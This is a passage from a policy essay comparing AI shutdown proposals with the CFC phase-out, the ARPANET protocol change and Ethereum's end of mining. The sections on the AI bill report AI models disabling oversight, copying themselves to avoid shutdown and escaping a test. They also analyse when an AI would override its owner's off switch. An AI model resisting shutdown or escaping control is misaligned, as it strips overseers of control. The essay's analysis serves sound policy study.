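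The Secretary of Homeland Security determines whether such an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If it has, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials check compliance through audits, the system's own data or on-site inspections. Because the company keeps the weights, a shutdown under the bill is reversible, as the June shutdown was.

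The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while it waits. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Putting the appeal after the shutdown protects the public from delay, but a company facing a mistaken order has to stop first and try to recover its losses later.

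A company would face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general rules and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger fine looks severe for a company at the revenue threshold, which earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more each day than the maximum fine, so if it cared only about money, it might keep the system running and pay. The government could then ask a court to intervene, which would probably worry the company more than the fine.

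The bill, from its definitions to its fines, depends on having an identifiable party to regulate, because an order must be addressed to someone and an inspection needs premises. The same law would work on the valley's wood merchant but hardly on its two hundred households, which would also fall far below any revenue threshold. Similarly, the bill does not reach models that anyone can download, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

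Lieu's office says that the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents, but it is unclear that the emergency power would have covered either, even though each system had only one owner. In June, people had talked a model past its safeguards, but nobody had died and no system had resisted its owner. OpenAI's models did escape, but from a structured test, which the bill exempts. The government could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment. However, one of the models was unreleased, and the definition of a covered entity refers to technology that the company makes available to others.

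On September 15, Hall reported that the bill was still in committee. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had himself just suggested mandatory kill switches, the same week that the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress.

### Would the machine allow it?

The bill's first trigger, interference with a shutdown instruction, suggests that a model might resist being shut down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said in a statement published by Lieu's office that advanced models have tried in controlled tests to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown.

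In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. Suppose its designers built it to do whatever benefits its owner, and it is considering an action worth U to the owner. The machine does not know U exactly, and U may be negative. It can act at once, which has an expected value of E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the owner free to switch it off.

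If the machine decides alone, the best it can do is the larger of E[U] and 0, written max(E[U], 0). Now suppose that it waits, and that the owner knows U and chooses rationally. The owner allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0) whatever U turns out to be. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than the average of either. Therefore

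E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and the machine never loses by waiting. It strictly gains if it thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

For example, a machine that pays a company's bills might receive an unusual invoice. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the invoice is genuine, in which case paying promptly is worth $10,000 to the company, and a 40 per cent chance that it is fraudulent, in which case paying loses $10,000. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10,000 − 0.4 × 10,000 = $2,000. If the machine waits for an owner who can tell whether the invoice is genuine, the company gains $10,000 in 60 per cent of cases and loses nothing in the others, for an expected value of $6,000. The off switch is therefore worth $4,000 to a machine with the same goals as its owner.

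Real owners make mistakes, so suppose this one misjudges the invoice with probability e, whether or not it is genuine. Waiting is then worth $6,000 − $10,000e, which beats the $2,000 from paying at once only if e is below 40 per cent, an easy standard to meet. But if the machine estimates a 95 per cent chance that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth $9,000 and waiting is worth $9,500 − $10,000e, so the owner must be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time for waiting to be better. In this example, a machine inclined to pay will wait only if the owner's chance of error is lower than the machine's estimate of its own.

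This is a serious limitation, because the machine gets more confident as it learns, while its owner may find its proposals harder to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine already certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the owner might make a mistake. A machine that is 99 per cent sure and wrong will override an owner who is right, even though it is trying to serve the owner's interests. If its designers have accidentally given it some other goal, the argument provides no reason for it to wait.

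The result is still useful to designers, since it gives them a reason to keep a machine uncertain about what its owner wants. But U measures only the value to the owner, who may profit from an action that harms other people. In that case, a perfectly obedient machine would propose the action, and a perfectly rational owner would leave the machine running.

### Using the switch

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who spoke of unplugging a cable, told Hall that such local measures could have dealt with the incidents so far. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested data-centre chips that need new authorisation every minute. Somebody would still have to decide to withhold authorisation, possibly before knowing all the facts. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School said companies need to decide in advance how they will respond, which might spare them from working it out during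 an emergency.

Vermeer doubted whether a company would accept the cost of using even a trivial switch. The June case fits this doubt, if Sacks' account is accurate. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable when officials asked, then withdrew it within hours of being ordered to. But Anthropic also thought the danger was minor, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done about a danger it considered serious.

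But cost alone can keep a system running even when everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose that shutting a system down for a day to fix a fault would cost a company $30 million. If the company leaves it on, there is a 2 per cent chance of an accident that does $3 billion of damage, of which the company would have to pay $1 billion. The company's expected loss is then $20 million, less than the cost of the shutdown, so it leaves the system on. The expected loss to everyone is $60 million, twice the cost of the shutdown.

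## CFCs: a halt that held, and the factories that broke it

The companies that made CFCs had similar incentives, since they kept the profits while other people suffered most of the damage. They were also spread over many countries, so no single government could order them all to stop. Governments did so together through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the best-documented case of countries jointly giving up a profitable technology. Its parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

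### A few makers and a great many users

CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. Around 1930 they began replacing refrigerator gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. Manufacturers later used CFCs to push deodorant out of cans, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean circuit boards. But because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light.

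The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the impact of their warning, the call for a boycott, and the treaty. Many Americans gave up CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Other uses kept growing, and by 1986 the world was using about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs a year.

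Roughly twenty chemical companies made almost all CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market and sold around $600 million worth a year, which was only about 2 per cent of its revenue. These figures suggest a world market of a little over $2 billion a year. The users had much more at stake, since American industry estimated that goods and services worth some $28 billion a year depended on CFCs in the United States alone.

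DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if the science showed a danger, but it resisted controls for years. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company also had a commercial reason to stop. Many firms could make CFCs, which sold cheaply, but few had the expertise to make the replacements, which would sell for several times the price.

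Different industries replaced CFCs in different ways. Spray can makers switched to propane and butane, and many electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid the need to clean them. Makers of refrigerators and car air conditioners mostly switched to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Foam makers first used HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and later switched to gases such as pentane. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to reduce them too.

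For the richest countries, the benefits of giving up CFCs far exceeded the costs. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's original cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country took part. If others joined, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion. These estimates run far into the future and depend on the value placed on a life, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the United States would still have had reason to make these cuts without any agreement.

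So American participation is weak evidence of whether a treaty can overcome a prisoner's dilemma. Poorer countries are a better test, because they had contributed little to the damage and many were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers.

### How the treaty made it costly to stay out

The treaty would take effect only after at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it, and only if they accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Both conditions had been met by 1 January 1989, according to a note in the copy held by Qanoon, an Omani legal database. They protected the countries that joined early from having to give up CFCs while most of the world kept using them. They did not directly punish countries that stayed out, which would benefit from the others' cuts anyway. But a small country could not block the treaty by refusing to sign, because the large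 consumers could start without it.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set a modest first schedule. Members had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by a fifth from 1993, and then halve it from 1998. They could cancel the last step by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption. Instead, they agreed in 1990 to end CFC consumption in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. Each tightening made staying out less attractive, because manufacturers in rich countries stopped designing equipment around CFCs. A country outside the treaty could keep using the gases, but it would have fewer machines that ran on them.

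The accounting rules added to the pressure. The text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1990), defines a member's consumption as "production plus imports minus exports". From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so every tonne a member sold to an outsider reduced the amount it could use at home. This made outsiders unattractive customers even before members stopped selling to them altogether.

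Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person received ten extra years to comply. Producers elsewhere could exceed their limits, by up to 15 per cent of their 1986 production at the halving stage, partly to supply these countries. A developing country that joined under these terms could therefore carry on much as before for a decade, with a more secure supply than it would have had outside the agreement.

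The trade rules were the main penalty. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. An amendment also banned exports of CFCs to non-members. A country outside the treaty could escape these rules only by showing that it was following the limits anyway, and then it had little reason not to join. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992, plausibly because the rules threatened those exports.

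China and India wanted money as well. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of switching. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund gave countries a direct reason to join, since one that stayed out would have to pay for its own transition later or do without one.

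An invented example shows why it took several measures. Suppose switching would cost a country's refrigerator makers $10 million a year for ever. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that is equivalent to $100 million today, while staying out costs nothing. A ten-year delay reduces the cost of joining to about $35 million. Suppose also that the trade rules cost an outsider $3 million a year in lost exports and more expensive gas, equivalent to $30 million today. Staying out is still slightly cheaper. If the Fund pays half the cost of switching, joining costs about $17 million, and the country joins. If any one of the three measures had been missing, the country would have stayed out.

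The treaty began with 24 countries and the European Economic Community as signatories. It is now one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. World consumption of CFCs fell by about 90 per cent between 1986 and 2001, to roughly 110,000 tonnes a year, and the ban on production for ordinary uses covered developing countries from 2010. Members have also kept paying into the Fund. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, although the Ozone Secretariat reports that nearly half of it is left over from earlier years.

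### Somebody starts making CFC-11 again

CFC-11 was the main CFC used to make insulating foam, and members had reported almost no production of it since 2006. Foam in buildings and refrigerators still held more than a million tonnes, which leaked out slowly. The gas lasts about 50 years in the air, and natural processes remove only about 2 per cent of it each year (Associated Press, 2018). Without new production, its concentration should have fallen slowly at first, then faster as less leaked from the old foam.

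Instead, the fall slowed. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the concentration had dropped by about 0.85 per cent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4 per cent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, to about 67,000 tonnes. The increase was only about 4 per cent of the peak emissions of the late 1980s, and the concentration was still falling, so anyone checking only for a fall would have missed the breach.

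As the fall in CFC-11 slowed, the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres widened by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 had begun to carry other industrial gases too, and the winds had brought that air from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years before. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. They warned, though, that the true increase in emissions might be only half as large if there had also been a change in the winds that carry the gas up to where sunlight destroys it.

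Montzka had already presented the anomaly at two conferences in 2016, under titles that asked whether emissions or the movement of air was responsible. The signal took about four years to become visible enough to discuss, and ruling out the innocent explanations well enough to publish took nearly two more. By the earlier calculation, a detection time that long deters a cheater only if the yearly loss after detection is nearly as large as the yearly gain from cheating. A factory owner who expects to close up and start another business when the inspectors come may lose almost nothing.

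A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution, and weather models to estimate where each plume had begun. Eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no suitable station nearby.

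People on the ground could identify the factories, which was not possible from measurements of the air. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* noted that the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and *The New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The chemical was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In this case the defectors were businesses breaking Chinese law, and the government, which had signed the treaty, gained little from the fraud but took the blame.

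The Chinese environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but promised a monitoring network and heavier penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. Officials inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and closed some illegal plants. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) points out that the inspectors found little production compared with the emissions scientists had measured. Either they missed most of the factories or many had already shut.

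Annual emissions nevertheless fell quickly, by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The table uses the revised estimates published in 2021, which correct for changes in the winds.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

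Each world total could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how long the gas lasts in the air, which affects every row in the same way, so the changes between rows are more reliable than the totals.

In a statement from CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test" that the treaty appeared to have passed. CFC-11 emissions fell soon after the publicity, but emissions in eastern China of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11. This suggests production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, perhaps before the first paper came out. Chinese officials may have begun enforcing the ban earlier, or the factories may have closed for other reasons. The timing fits the view that exposure stopped the cheating but does not prove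 it.

Stopping production also did not undo all of the damage. Most of the illegal gas probably went into foam, which leaks it slowly, so Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that factories had secretly made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, far more than had escaped into the air. Between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes may still be in walls and refrigerators. EFCTC, which represents European fluorocarbon producers, argued that the extra emissions added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the ozone layer even if they continued. Montzka and colleagues also expected limited harm, but only if the reductions lasted. They estimated that continued production could have added at least five times as much chlorine by 2100.

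### What the monitors have found since

China's emissions of CFC-12, once the most common refrigerant, have kept falling, according to *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The treaty's most damaging weakness may now be a legal exemption, which could do more harm than the secret factories did. Companies can make unlimited amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, meaning raw material for other products, as long as their governments report it (Reimann, 2026). Scientists used to assume that about 0.5 per cent of this material escaped. Reimann's team projected 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

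Countries also report less HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and another gas the treaty controls, than scientists find in the air. In November 2026 the treaty's members encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily and asked for more research. They discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them. The World Meteorological Organization warned that the existing network was shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). With fewer stations, any new illegal factory could take longer to find than the last ones did.

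The size of the ozone hole is a poor guide to whether anyone is cheating, because it depends heavily on each year's weather over Antarctica. The hole was small in 2025, then the largest in a decade in 2026, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). But the long-term recovery remained on track in both years. If current policies stay in place, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

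### Is this a precedent for AI?

CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so an instrument in Hawaii can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong without anyone's permission. AI has no equivalent emission. A data centre training a forbidden model uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but so does one running permitted software, and a copied model gives off nothing. Verifying a halt on AI would therefore need another method, probably with more cooperation from the parties being inspected.

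An AI halt would also need faster detection. Exposing the CFC-11 breach took more than five years, whereas the secret AI programme in Gan's example needs a year at most to catch up. The delay was tolerable for the ozone layer because the damage was roughly proportional to the amount of gas released. If one hidden AI system could cause a catastrophe, a halt that stopped 96 per cent of the activity might achieve very little.

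An older or more specialised AI model can substitute for a frontier model in much of the work that a business wants done, but it can't provide the advantage of having a better model than everyone else, which is much of what companies and armed forces are paying for. Refrigerator makers did not need a better gas than their competitors, and once everybody had to switch, nobody lost customers by switching.

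Limits on AI have some of the producer support that the CFC phase-out had. The heads of several AI companies called for slower progress in September 2026, as DuPont eventually called for an end to CFCs. But DuPont expected to sell the replacement. An AI company that stops training new models can keep selling its old ones, but it has no comparable replacement that would make stopping profitable.

A defender of the precedent can reply that these advantages look larger in hindsight. In 1987 nobody had a replacement ready for most refrigerators or car air conditioners. DuPont had largely dropped its research into substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, once it seemed likely. Limits on AI might similarly push money into safer designs. This is a good point about incentives, but the chemists already knew which molecules were promising and mostly had to find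 out how to make them cheaply and whether they were toxic. AI researchers have no comparable list of designs that would be both as capable as frontier models and reliably safe.

The treaty also began with a weak promise and became stricter as governments learned they could keep it. An AI agreement might likewise start with reporting and a modest slowdown. This approach suited a problem that developed over decades, but it would suit AI less well if the most dangerous systems were only a year or two away.

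The treaty's trade rules may carry over best to AI. A country outside the treaty could have built its own CFC plant with ordinary chemical engineering, but very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Those companies would be a chokepoint, so refusing to supply outside countries could hurt those countries more than it did in the ozone case. But they would still have the chips they already own, and they would have a reason to develop their own.

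The American estimate of 1988 suggests that a government would not need to trust its rivals before stopping its own AI projects if it expected them to do its own people that much harm. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole, but they could measure the hole and had a theory for calculating how much worse each extra tonne of gas would make it. Nobody can yet calculate the harm from an extra data centre in that way.

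## The ARPANET's change of protocol on 1 January 1983

The computers on the ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew, had used the same protocol for over ten years, and it still worked. On 1 January 1983 the network's operators stopped carrying it, and any computer staying connected needed a new one. The computers could not give up the old protocol one at a time, as refrigerator manufacturers could with CFCs, because computers need a shared protocol to communicate, while a refrigerator works the same whatever gas other refrigerators use.

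A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange data, such as how to write an address and what to do if part of a message is lost. Two computers that follow different protocols cannot communicate, even if a cable connects them. The old protocol, NCP, relied on the ARPANET's own switching nodes to deliver every message intact. Robert Kahn, who helped design its replacement, explains in Telepolis' *Celebrating the Birthday of the Internet* that NCP could not specify a machine on another network or handle lost data. A radio network loses data whenever a vehicle drives into a tunnel. The replacement, TCP/IP, made the computers at each end responsible for recovering lost data, so it could run across many kinds of network.

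Engineers called those computers hosts. Each belonged to a university, company or military site that maintained its own software, while a single operator ran the switching nodes between them.

### Why nobody wanted to go first

The first host to leave NCP or the last to stay on it would have had no other host to communicate with, which made this an assurance game. Switching early also took more work. Sites had many makes of computer, and each make needed its own version of TCP/IP and new programs for mail, file transfer and remote login. A site that waited might have been able to borrow a version that somebody else had already debugged.

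A host could avoid being cut off by running both protocols for a while. Postel (1981) built the changeover around this idea in *NCP/TCP transition plan*. The plan is better known as RFC 801, after its number in the series of memos that the network's engineers used to share their work.

Jon Postel asked every site to begin work on TCP/IP by 1 January 1982. New hosts were to use only TCP/IP, and he expected most existing hosts to run both TCP/IP and the older protocol, NCP, during the year. Relay hosts would connect those that could not yet communicate directly. To use a computer that ran the other protocol, a person would log in to a relay and from there log in to the destination. To move a file, they would copy it to the relay and then fetch it from there. Most hosts were to have TCP/IP by July, and the last were to finish in November. NCP and the relays were to be shut down in January 1983.

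Postel worried about overloading the relays, so he made projections, which he called "rather speculative", of how many hosts would be using each protocol during the year. The projections also show how much a host would lose by not converting. The last two columns below are derived from them and exclude connections through relays.

| Date | Hosts with both | NCP only | TCP/IP only | Other hosts an NCP-only host could reach | Other hosts a TCP/IP-only host could reach |
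|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 99% | 11% |
| July 1982 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 82% | 60% |
| December 1982 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 71% | 92% |
| 1 January 1983 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0% | 100% |

Running both protocols made it safe for sites to convert early, but it also let them convert late with little trouble. In the last month of the plan, a site that had done nothing could still have reached 71 per cent of the other hosts directly and many of the rest through a relay. The serious loss came only when the other hosts stopped using NCP, so the network needed a flag day, a fixed date on which every party in a network must change over at once.

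### Making people believe the date

The Office of the Secretary of Defense had ordered the change for all military networks, according to the Defense Communications Agency's *ARPANET Newsletter* (1980). The agency managed the ARPANET and could enforce the order through the network's switching nodes. NCP messages had their own channel number, so a node could reject them and still pass TCP/IP messages. The sender would get a reply saying that communication was "administratively prohibited".

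The agency tested the shutdown of NCP before the deadline. It scheduled a four-hour trial for 1 October 1982 and full-day trials for 15 November and for 13 and 14 December, during which hosts that had only NCP could not use the network. Rudy Nedved warned his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University about the first trial in a post preserved in *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982). When he discovered that it fell on a Friday, he added, "I thought the ARPANET people were going to be nice about it".

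Vint Cerf, who had led the internet project at the Pentagon's research agency, recalled in *How the Internet Came to Be* (1993) that the blocks were meant to convince people that the managers were serious. They caused "a lot of hubbub", he wrote, except among those already running TCP/IP. In an assurance game, such a demonstration frightens the stragglers and also gives a site that is willing to move a reason to think the others will probably move too. By early December, Muuss was passing on word from the agency that the date was "rock solid" (*TCP/IP Conversion Date*, 1982).

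Many sites were still not ready. Digital Equipment Corporation released TCP/IP for one of its main operating systems on 15 December, and Carnegie Mellon did not expect to have it installed until the end of January. On 23 December Howard Wactlar told colleagues there that the university had reasonably stable TCP/IP connections with only five other sites. He expected several months of poor service.

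### What happened in January

Andrew Malis had written the code that blocked NCP, and he switched it on from the network's control centre on New Year's Day. Malis (2023) recalled in *Memories of Flag Day?* that sites had been able to apply for exemptions in advance, but that more sites got them once the telephone calls started. The list of exempt sites grew for a few days and then shrank as hosts got their new software working.

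On 13 January the agency published a list of 41 hosts that could still use NCP, along with two test ports and a gateway. The ARPANET had a little over 200 hosts, according to the National Research Council's *Transport protocols for Department of Defense data networks* (1985), so about a fifth were exempt. Several were at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which had plenty of computing expertise. At least one host on the list, at the University of Delaware, was not late but needed both protocols because it forwarded mail between them. The agency gave 23 of the hosts until 1 February and the rest until 1 May at the latest.

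An exemption had limited value because it let a host exchange NCP messages only with others on the list, and their number fell with each departure. A factory exempt from a ban on CFCs, by contrast, could gain customers as its competitors closed.

David Smallberg, a researcher, tested the hosts every week to see which accepted TCP connections. His figures cover the wider early internet as well as the ARPANET. Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, list these results for remote login:

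| Date | Hosts that accepted a connection | Hosts tested |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | 83 | 315 |
| 28 December 1982 | 95 | 314 |
| 4 January 1983 | 151 | 315 |
| 11 January 1983 | 171 | 323 |
| 22 February 1983 | 190 | 325 |

The count could never have reached the total, because some machines were switched off during each test and about 37 did not offer such services. Even so, the December figures fell far short of the plan, which called for most hosts to be ready by July and all of them by November. Nobody enforced those dates, and sites largely missed them. The count then rose by 56 in the week that included the flag day. Part of that rise may only reflect machines coming back on after Christmas, but the count kept rising afterwards, which supports Malis' view that NCP would have lasted much longer without enforcement.

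How long the disruption lasted depends on what is counted. The National Research Council found that the network kept operating throughout and returned to normal service "in a few months". A few sites were down for as long as three months, according to Living Internet. In his message *Question* (2020), Alex McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET, dated the end of the conversion to June, but the Network Information Center's *DDN Newsletter No. 27* described it on 17 June 1983 as still under way for a few hosts. Malis remembered very few hosts without TCP/IP by the end of the year.

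### An operator with a switch

The small number of hosts made the changeover manageable. An official could publish the exempt hosts in a single message, with a date beside each, and Malis could deal with their managers by telephone. But the missed dates of 1982 suggest that having few hosts would not have been enough on its own.

The switching nodes were a chokepoint that a single agency controlled. They also solved the problem of verification, because all NCP traffic on the ARPANET had to pass through a node that would recognise it, so detection was almost immediate. A site could still use NCP inside its own building, but not to reach other sites.

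The agency had little to lose by blocking its users. Government sponsors paid for the network, which cost about $5 million a year to run, and only military personnel and people working on government contracts or grants could use it. An operator that depended on subscriptions might have worried about losing angry customers to a competitor. The agency could not install new software on anybody's computer, but it could decide what its own network carried. In that respect it was closer to the owner of a single AI system than to the governments that negotiated over CFCs.

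The ARPANET also had a replacement protocol that people had already used. Researchers built the first experimental versions of TCP in 1974, and several military contractors ran it alongside NCP for years before the deadline. The National Research Council counted about thirty hosts using it in the final six months. The sites whose software arrived late were waiting for a version that would run on their machines, but people already knew that the protocol itself worked. The cryptocurrency Ethereum later made a similar planned changeover without a government agency to enforce it.

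### IPv6, the changeover without a date

Part of TCP/IP also eventually needed replacing. In the version adopted in 1983, now called IPv4, each address has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4 billion addresses (Internet Society, 2016). This was ample for a few hundred hosts but is too few now that many people own several connected devices. Engineers published a successor, IPv6, in 1995. Its addresses have 128 binary digits, enough for any foreseeable number of machines, but a computer that has only IPv6 cannot exchange data directly with one that has only IPv4.

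As on the ARPANET, the engineers expected networks to run both protocols until everyone had the new one. Thirty years later, networks are still running both. In 2025, by Google's measurements, nearly half of the people who used its services reached them over IPv6. The share who have left IPv4 is smaller, because most IPv6 users still have some way of reaching IPv4.

Suppose there are 100 networks, and each spends $1 million a year on every protocol it runs. Ninety run both IPv4 and IPv6, and ten run only IPv4. Those ten can already reach everybody, so replacing IPv4 with IPv6 would cost each of them $5 million and bring it no benefit. The other ninety together spend $90 million a year on IPv4, which they now need only to reach the ten. Converting the ten would cost $50 million once and pay for itself in seven months, but all the savings would go to the other networks. If nine of the ten converted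 and one refused, the other 99 would still have to keep IPv4 running to reach it.

Running both protocols therefore protects networks that move early, but it also removes the penalty for moving late. The shortage of IPv4 addresses should put some pressure on networks to move, but internet providers have eased it by having many customers share one address. Sharing is awkward to manage, though most customers never notice it.

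The ninety could in principle pay the ten to convert, much as rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs, but nobody collects the money. Nor can anybody block IPv4 everywhere. InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* says the scale of the modern internet makes another flag day impossible. Scale does make it harder, but the lack of an operator matters at least as much. Google is large enough to get every provider's attention, but if it alone refused IPv4 connections, it would turn away about half of its users, who could switch to a rival search engine within seconds. A group of the largest companies might avoid that problem by acting together, but each would have to trust the others to go through with it.

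### Nobody had to do without

The owners of the ARPANET's hosts lost a protocol they had no particular reason to want. They cared about sending mail, moving files and using distant computers, and they could still do all of this after the changeover. Cerf (1980) made clear in *Comments on NCP/TCP mail service transition strategy* that the aim from the start was service at least as good as before. Hosts also gained access to other networks. A site's reasons for resisting were therefore the cost of the work and a few months of trouble, both temporary.

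This also explains why the halt lasted. Secretly returning to NCP would have been pointless once nearly everyone had left it. The foam makers who returned to CFC-11, by contrast, saved money on every batch.

If the agency had instead ordered sites to give up computer networking, it could have blocked TCP/IP in the same nodes just as easily. But the sites would have had a strong reason to evade the order, and they could have leased their own lines or tried existing commercial networks. The government retired the ARPANET itself in 1990, after its users had moved to newer and faster networks.

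## Ethereum stopped mining by consent, Bitcoin outlived a ban

On the ARPANET, one agency could block the old protocol in its own switching nodes. Cryptocurrencies have no such operator, yet in September 2022 the users of Ethereum, the most popular one after Bitcoin, ended the mining that had kept it running for seven years. China had ordered its Bitcoin miners to stop in June 2021. Many did, but by the end of that year the network had almost as much computing power as before, and some of it was still in China.

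### What miners do

A cryptocurrency is a shared record of who has paid whom, and thousands of computers each keep a copy of it. New payments enter the record in batches called blocks. Miners compete to add the next block by running machines that guess numbers until one passes a mathematical test. The winner receives newly created coins, while the other machines have used their electricity for nothing, as Popular Science's *Ethereum finally completed 'The Merge'* points out.

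The expense protects the record, because anyone trying to rewrite old payments would have to redo the guessing for those blocks and then overtake everyone else, which takes more than half of the network's computing power. Engineers call this system proof of work.

The miners have no employer who could dismiss them. Each user's software checks that a new block follows the rules, regardless of who mined it or where. The programmers who write that software cannot install it on anyone else's computer. A government can seize the machines on its own territory, but other copies of the record survive, and a miner abroad can add the next block.

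### How Ethereum replaced its miners

Ethereum's community was discussing a replacement for mining as early as 2014, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Ethereum Merge*. Under the replacement, called proof of stake, people known as validators deposit coins as collateral and take turns adding blocks. A validator who cheats loses some of the deposit. Developers ran this system from December 2020 on a separate network, the Beacon Chain. Mining on Ethereum ended on 15 September 2022, when the two networks merged, as described in *The Merge* on Ethereum's website.

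No official could order this. Anyone may propose a change to Ethereum, and the developers argue about it in public until they roughly agree. Independent teams then write it into their own versions of the software. The Ethereum Foundation's *Gray Glacier Announcement* (2022) names four of these versions. A team that slipped in an unpopular change would risk losing its users to the others. Everyone who runs a copy then decides whether to install the new version. A computer that still has the old version when the change takes effect stays on the old chain, under the old rules. When a smaller upgrade took effect in June 2022, only a small fraction of the computers missed it, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Activates 'Grey Glacier' Hard Fork, Merge Likely in September*.

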